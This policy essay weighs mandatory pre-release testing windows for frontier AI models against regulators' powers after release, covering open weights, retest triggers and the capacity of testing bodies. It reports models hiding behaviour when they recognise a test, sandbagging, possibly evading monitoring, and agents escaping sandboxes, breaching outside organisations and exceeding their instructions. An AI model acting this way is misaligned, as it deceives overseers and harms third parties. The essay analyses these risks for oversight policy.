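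A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 0.4 percent of tests, down from 13 percent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. The researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

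The same doubt has affected tests of released models. Apollo raised it about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, and later about GPT-6 Astra. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. In April 2026, UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

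Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. During UK AISI's cyber tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people. The institute could not be certain how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional, and it described its early evidence as mixed. Such cases make it hard to judge what a model would do if it knew its actions were real.

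A longer window does not remove this problem. In the toy model, suppose an AI model hides a bad tendency whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. Only 64 of the 640 hours of testing over 20 days could then reveal the tendency, and the chance of finding it would fall from 96 to 27 percent. If the model recognised every test, the chance would be zero however long the window lasted.

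A model's ability to detect testing is mainly a problem for tests of how it tends to behave. Once testers have a jailbreak that produces a working attack, it hardly matters whether the model detected the test. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but successful attacks in a test still prove a minimum level of skill.

With more time, testers could build more realistic environments, which might make the model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. They can also examine the activity of the model's artificial neurons for signs that it is withholding an ability. Charnock and colleagues report that such full access has been useful on open models, but that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones. The model's written reasoning is easier to share, but companies have often shown evaluators only selected examples, according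 to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Records of real use offer evidence that a staged test cannot, because the model has no test to recognise. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught Sol misbehaving quite openly, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse conduct. But it warned that if later models showed much less misconduct, they might only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks testers cannot determine whether this has happened through an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A law could grant them that access, starting well before a release and continuing afterwards.

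## What each kind of power can still prevent

An authority can only prevent harm that has not yet happened, and a developer can only carry out an order while it still controls the model. Both conditions still hold months after release for some harms, but for others one of them fails on release day or earlier.

### Hosted models, published weights and stolen copies

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter, remove a feature or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. This stops further misuse but does not undo what users have already done. A criminal keeps the attack code the model wrote, and someone who has learned how to make a weapon still knows how.

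A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes these options as "lost permanently". Refusal training stays in the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily. Theft has the same effect, and it can happen as soon as the weights exist. Heron, the imagined model, could be stolen months before its public launch.

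| Harm | What an order after release can still do |
|---|---|
| Repeated misuse of a hosted model | Stop further misuse with a filter, closed accounts or suspension |
| An attack on launch day using a hosted model | Protect later victims but not the first ones |
| Dangerous knowledge that a user has gained | Stop the model from teaching others |
| Misuse of published weights | Keep the developer from publishing a stronger version |
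| Misuse of stolen weights | Make the developer protect its next model better |
| An agent's escape during training or internal testing | Improve the company's security for next time |

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai offered the model through its own service in the meantime, while vetted security partners evaluated it. The weights became available for download on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai could still have changed or withdrawn the model until then, but nobody has been able to since.

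Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged 4 months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so it could be closer to 8 months. In cyber security, UK AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

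That is still close enough to matter. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Anyone with the weights can try the same, and an order to Z.ai would not stop them.

A government can achieve less by restricting a closed model once an open-weight model has matched it. If an open-weight model matched Heron four months after Heron's launch on 9 August 2027, anyone could download a model with similar abilities from early December. An order to withdraw Heron after that would protect very little. Testing before release has the same limitation. A law that covered only the leading closed models could give defenders time to prepare, but it could not stop open models from catching up.

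A government that blocked open weights would also lose their benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately, and the provider cannot change it or take it away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous version, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

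If a developer hosts a model before publishing its weights, an authority with post-market powers has a last chance to act. The French company Mistral opened Mistral Large 4 to customers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). It is not clear from Mistral's documents whether the model counts as posing systemic risk. If it does, the AI Office could have examined it during those 23 days and tried to restrict it under Article 93. But Mistral did not have to wait for the office, which had not yet evaluated any model that quickly.

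### Harm before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Independent security researchers also reported agents escaping from test environments, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

Some of these models were unreleased, including the internal models that OpenAI's agents ran on. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model in Anthropic's cases. The tests dated back to April, so Opus 4.7, which went on sale on 16 April, and Mythos 5, which reached its first partners on 9 June, could each have been unreleased at the time of its breach.

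A duty that applies only when a model is released would not have covered the internal models. Even if it had, testing the models might not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration error in the test environment, which an inspector could have found by examining the environment itself. More testing can add to this danger, as it did in UK AISI's cyber tests, so a law that requires capability tests should also set rules for how testers isolate the models.

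Release may also become a less useful trigger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects that companies may increasingly hold back their best systems from outside customers to gain a competitive advantage. A rule that began at release would not cover a model the company never released, even if the company relied on it every day.

Lawmakers could move the trigger to the start of a large training run, which has a clear date. Heron's developer starts training on 11 January. There is no model to test then, but an authority could already inspect the sandboxes and the protection of the weights. California's expert group wants independent testing during training as well as at later stages.

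First internal use is another possible trigger for an assessment. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required one before practical internal use, but it exempted training and evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation. Kwon and Casper warn more generally that a blurred line between exempt research and regulated deployment can leave working internal systems outside the rules.

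Other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments and OpenAI's periodic ones, rely on regular reviews rather than a single date. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) separates internal-use risk reports from updates to a model's main report.

A law meant to prevent escapes could instead apply from the point when a developer first lets a powerful model use tools, whether for work, training or evaluation. For Heron, that might be in early May, as post-training begins. Developers run such agents constantly, so requiring permission for every run would halt research. The authority could inspect the environment once, then again when the developer changed its security or connected it to new systems.

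### When a changed model needs another test

A test result can become outdated without a new large training run. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after its release and found that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model, though it was well below the best closed American models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same summer. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai reports that the score on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model exploits flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. European law would not count GLM-5.3 as a new model, so a rule that covered only new models would have missed this change.

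A model can gain ability without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this can happen when the model uses more computation on each answer, or when developers put it inside software that gives it tools and a lasting memory. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that generates many attempts. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'.

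New permissions can also make a tolerable fault dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to go beyond its instructions mattered more when a user let it delete virtual machines than it would have in a conversation. Heron gets new tools on 4 October, and testers will not have seen what it does with them.

A sensible rule would require a retest when:

- the model's scores on dangerous abilities rise by a set amount;
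- the developer gives it tools or permissions that let it affect new systems;
- the developer allows much more computation per answer;
- the developer weakens a safeguard or opens the model to a wider group;
- the developer decides to publish the weights of a model it has only hosted.

The retesting rule should compare each version of a model with the last one that outsiders tested. If it required a retest only when a score rose 10 percent from the previous version, a developer could raise the score by 8 percent six times without another test. The score would then be 59 percent higher than the tested version's (1.08⁶ ≈ 1.59).

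Not every retest needs to be thorough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that ordinary remote access may be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability calls for partial access to the model's internal workings. They recommend full access, including the ability to train the model further, for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. The developer can keep the old version running during a retest, so customers would wait only for the new features.

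The last item on the list matters even if the developer changes nothing in the model. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy under which approval to offer a model on its own servers does not cover publishing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models it is considering for download with the service's protections switched off, because a downloaded copy may run without them. Once the weights are public, outsiders can add tools or remove refusals, and a duty on DeepSeek to retest would not apply to them. The test before publication therefore has to include the changes they are likely to make.

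### The argument for a mandated window

The case for requiring a testing window before release depends on four premises:

1. Nobody can reverse some of the harms that a released model makes possible.
2. A test can reveal the danger in time.
3. Developers will not reliably wait for the test unless the law makes them.
4. The state will act on the result.

Irreversible harm is most likely when a developer publishes a model's weights. With most hosted models, the developer can at least stop further misuse. A window for testing before release would therefore be most useful for models with published weights, but the White House framework reportedly leaves them out, and China's filing rules do not appear to cover them.

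Tests have revealed some dangers in time. Before GPT-6 Astra's launch, UK AISI found that the model attacked targets outside its assignment. But Fable 5's testers missed Amazon's method, and some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find. A testing window works best for showing what a model can do. It is less reliable for detecting rare behaviour or assessing safeguards that thousands of people will later try to defeat.

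Developers sometimes delay or withhold models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release. Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, partly for security reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. DeepSeek's new policy covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains.

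But these companies chose when to wait and for how long. A year before its policy, DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with open weights, apparently without first testing its safety, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while UK AISI was still testing it. Mistral promised on 6 October to publish its weights by the end of the month and did so, though it conceded that the model could make real attacks easier. Z.ai's two weeks would barely cover the automated tests and manual elicitation that UK AISI recommends. These cases justify the word "reliably" in the premise.

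A government could also reward developers for waiting to release a model until it has been tested. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish open-weight models, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. These conditions would not bind a developer that did not want the protection.

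The weakest premise is that the state will act on a bad result. No government delayed a launch because of the jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 or UK AISI's findings on Astra. Chinese officials do hold back services that fail their tests, but those tests mainly concern content. Even if the state ignores a bad result, a window before release can still give a willing developer time to fix the problem. That supports giving testers early access, but it is a much weaker reason for forcing every developer to wait.

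### The argument for relying on powers after release

Those who would rely on post-market powers need a different set of premises:

1. Most harm builds up over time, so stopping it later still prevents most of the damage.
2. The authority will learn of the danger soon enough.
3. It will then act quickly and sensibly.
4. The developer will still be able to carry out the order.
5. The prospect of inspection will make developers test carefully before launch.

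Many harms build up gradually. If a jailbreak helps criminals write fraudulent messages, blocking it after a week prevents most of the fraud it would have caused in a year. But a biological attack could do most of its damage before anyone traced it to a model. In such cases, acting afterwards protects people only from further attacks.

Authorities have often relied on others to find problems. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5, and the European Commission learned of some escapes from the press. Monitoring can help with a hosted model, because the developer has records of its use. When people download the weights and run the model on their own computers, neither the developer nor the authority can see what they do with it.

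American officials acted within three days of Fable 5's launch, but they had no published standard, and their order was far broader than the flaw seemed to require. The European Commission has clearer procedures, but by December it had done no more than request information. No case so far has combined speed with a careful legal process, though the European powers were then only four months old.

Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai could not have complied with an order to withdraw its model, GLM-5.3, once people had downloaded it. An authority that can act only after open weights are published would have to focus on the companies that host them, or help potential victims repair their systems.

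There is little evidence yet on whether the prospect of inspection makes developers more careful. The AI Office had not fined any frontier model developer by early December. DeepSeek adopted its policy even though no Chinese rule appears to have required a safety review before it published weights. Developers may therefore have other reasons to test carefully, such as protecting their reputation with customers.

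## What a testing window costs, and who pays

A 30-day testing window does not have to delay a launch by 30 days. A developer usually has work of its own to finish before release, such as tuning its filters and preparing its servers, and government testers can examine the model in the meantime. The launch slips only if the window outlasts this work. If the window lasts *W* days and the developer has *R* days of preparation left when it hands over the model, then:

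delay = max(0, *W* − *R*)

A 30-day window delays the launch by 5 days if 25 days of preparation are left, and by 30 days if none are left.

If the developer of Heron, the imagined model, hands it over as soon as it is ready for staff to use, *R* is zero days for a window before internal use, 42 days for one before partner access, and 84 days for one before the public launch.

An early handover, however, gives testers less time with the version that customers will use. If the developer in the first example finishes its safeguards on day 25, testers get only five days with that version, and the launch is delayed by the same five days. A law that tried to remove the delay entirely would leave no time to test the finished safeguards.

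### Windows and the pace of releases

Frontier models do not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI found that a new model took first place on its Capabilities Index 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

The table compares this median lead of 49 days with the windows in the signed executive order and its earlier draft, and with the 14 days that some companies wanted, according to IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

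| Window | Share of a median lead | Delay with 25 days of preparation left | Delay with none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | None | 14 days |
| 30 days | 61% | 5 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 184% | 65 days | 90 days |

A developer that had to wait 90 days could easily lose its lead before launching. If it still had 25 days of preparation left when testing began, a 30-day window would delay the launch by only five days, about a tenth of the median lead.

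These shares probably overstate what a company would lose, because Epoch AI counts models rather than companies. In December 2024, for example, o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. Some leads are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. In Epoch AI's later data, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, and each model's margin of uncertainty spanned more than ten points. Epoch AI changed the index's method on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so a new count might give a different median.

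A delay does less damage if every leading developer faces the same one. Suppose company A plans to launch a model on 1 March and company B plans to overtake it on 19 April, 49 days later. If both launches are delayed by 30 days, users wait a month longer for each model, but A still leads for 49 days. If only A's launch is delayed, its lead shrinks to 19 days, and if only B's is, A's lead grows to 79.

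Equal windows can still cause unequal delays. If company A has 25 days of preparation left when a 30-day window starts and company B has none, A's release is delayed by 5 days and B's by 30. Companies could reduce this difference by planning when they hand over their models, but only if they know the rule well in advance. They could do nothing about a queue at the testing body, which would delay whoever came last.

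### Objections to making developers wait

American developers worry most about losing ground to Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. A 30-day delay would use up about a seventh of the average gap or a quarter of the smallest. A 90-day delay would use up nearly three-quarters of the smallest, so the objection is much stronger against the longer window.

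If every American release came 30 days late, the American lead over Chinese models would shrink once, from about seven months to six, because developers can keep training their next model while officials test the current one. The lead would keep shrinking only if a company needed the revenue or user data from one release to build the next. A delay would also slow any Chinese developer that trains its models on the answers of American ones.

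This reply assumes that nobody has stolen the model. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. A thief could use a model during the testing window while paying customers waited. That would make each day of waiting more harmful, but it is mainly a reason to protect the weights better.

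Users would also get the benefits of a new model later. They would still have the previous model, so they would miss only the improvement, which may be small for someone who uses it to write emails and large for a laboratory. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But people who support safety rules in general may not support a 90-day wait.

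The harm from delaying a release is easiest to see in computer security. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos caused the increase, which the timing does not prove, keeping the model from partners for another month could have delayed the discovery of about a thousand serious flaws. Testing during a staged release would avoid most of this delay, but a partner could still misuse the model.

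A window may also favour large companies. An established developer can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one model has no income from it until the launch. In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan compares mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. The harm depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays for compliance, and the blueprint settles neither. Congress could have the government pay for the tests and publish the requirements so that newcomers could prepare as early as their larger rivals.

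Political leverage is harder to remove. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that involving officials in decisions about early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon had already barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic had sued. An official with the power to add 30 days to one company's wait could erase more than half of a median lead without formally refusing anything.

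De Mooy proposes a fixed window with a published threshold and automatic release at the end, which would give officials less of this power than the informal requests of 2026 did. If officials must give written reasons for a longer review, they should also have to give them for a shorter one, because letting one company launch three weeks before its rival would be a valuable favour.

### When several countries want to test

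If the United States, Britain and the EU each required a 30-day testing window and ran them one after another, a developer would wait up to 90 days. If it needed 25 of those days to prepare the release anyway, testing would delay the release by up to 65 days, compared with 5 if all three tested at once.

The United States briefly moved towards such a sequence in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

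Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the White House then dropped the request.

The American request would have given defenders in the United States a head start, but also kept the models from experienced testers during the weeks when the testers' findings would have been most useful. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies share a model with trusted outside evaluators before or alongside CAISI's review. Governments could go further by dividing the work, with one testing cyber abilities and another biological ones, and accepting each other's results. They would have to agree on methods first,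 and CAISI might be unable to share tests based on American secrets.

### Whether the testing bodies could keep up

None of the three main bodies appears to have published how many releases it could test in a year, so any figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's data include at least 11 American models from the first half of 2026 that scored higher than GPT-5, counting each "Pro" version and its standard version as one model. At that pace, about 22 would need testing each year.

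Suppose each release takes a team of ten people six weeks to test, with four weeks for automated tests and manual elicitation and two for setup and retesting. A team that works 46 weeks a year could test seven or eight models. Suppose also that each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing power and premises. The table shows the most testing each body could do if it devoted all its money or safety staff to it.

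| Body | Resources | Teams | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | 2 | 15 |
| AI Office | 40 safety staff | 4 | 30 |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | 20 | 150 |

On these assumptions, CAISI could not test every release even if it dropped all its other work. The AI Office could test them all only if it stopped enforcing the AI Act. UK AISI could do it with three of its 20 teams, which would leave most of its budget for research.

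Releases also tend to bunch. Four of the 11 models came out between 5 and 19 February. If each had needed a 30-day window, all four windows would have been open from 20 January to 5 February, and CAISI would have had two teams for four models. It could have made two developers wait, tested all four less thoroughly, or let the deadline pass on some of them.

In the toy model of flaw-finding, four testers who spend 20 working days on one model have a 96 percent chance of finding the easier flaw. If they split up across four models, the chance for each model falls to 55 percent. If no testers are available, the chance is zero, but the developer still has to delay the launch.

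The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, or about $4.5 million per release if CAISI spent it all on testing 22 releases a year. Congress could recover the money through fees on developers, as it does for drug reviews. A $4.5 million fee would be about 0.9 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, so smaller companies would probably need a discount.

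CAISI would need more than money. Khan thinks that even with $100 million, it would be limited mainly by the cost of scarce experts and classified computing facilities, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Congress could let CAISI hire faster, but the centre would still have to compete with industry salaries. Many qualified people have worked for the companies they would be testing, so the centre would need conflict-of-interest rules. Its staff would also need security clearances and reliable ways to receive secret information from other agencies. OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

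CAISI was far from that in November 2026. Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in, according to ABC News. Building tests also takes time. CAISI and Scale AI announced their partnership in February 2025, but the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared more than a year and a half later, according to FedScoop.

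UK AISI is much better funded. It has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and in October the government promised it another £120 million. Britain will still depend partly on the companies it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will give its new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Such help saves public money, but a government that relies on it may be reluctant to criticise the donors.

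### The cost of acting after release

Doing without a testing window may cause other problems for a country. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5, customers lost a model they had already built into their work, while rival developers kept selling theirs. A suspension like this delays developers unequally and disrupts customers more than a late launch would.

Suppose that one day of suspension is three times as bad as one day of delay before launch. A window that delayed every launch by 5 days would then be worth the delay if it prevented one 18-day suspension in about every 11 releases (18 × 3 ÷ 5 ≈ 11). If it delayed every launch by 30 days, it would have to prevent one in roughly every two. This comparison leaves out the harm that attackers could do before a suspension, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for a window. The comparison also assumes that testers would find the flaw,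 which Fable 5's testers failed to do.

A narrow repair, such as the one officials could have ordered for Fable 5, would make action after release much less disruptive. But repairs made under pressure cause their own problems, such as Fable 5's overcautious new filter. On 22 October, after AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, governments and companies around the world shut down websites while they hurried to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The flaws were in other people's software, so an order against an AI model would not have repaired them. A staged release with time for patches might have spared some website owners the rush.

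A company can plan for a testing window of known length, but it cannot know when a regulator will order a change after launch or how extensive that change will be. Its customers face the same uncertainty and may pay for a second supplier as a backup. However, a mandatory window applies to every model the law covers, while most models will never be subject to such an order.

The two approaches also burden different people. Developers, their customers and taxpayers pay for a testing window. If a dangerous model reaches the public without one, it may harm a hospital or a water company that has never used it.
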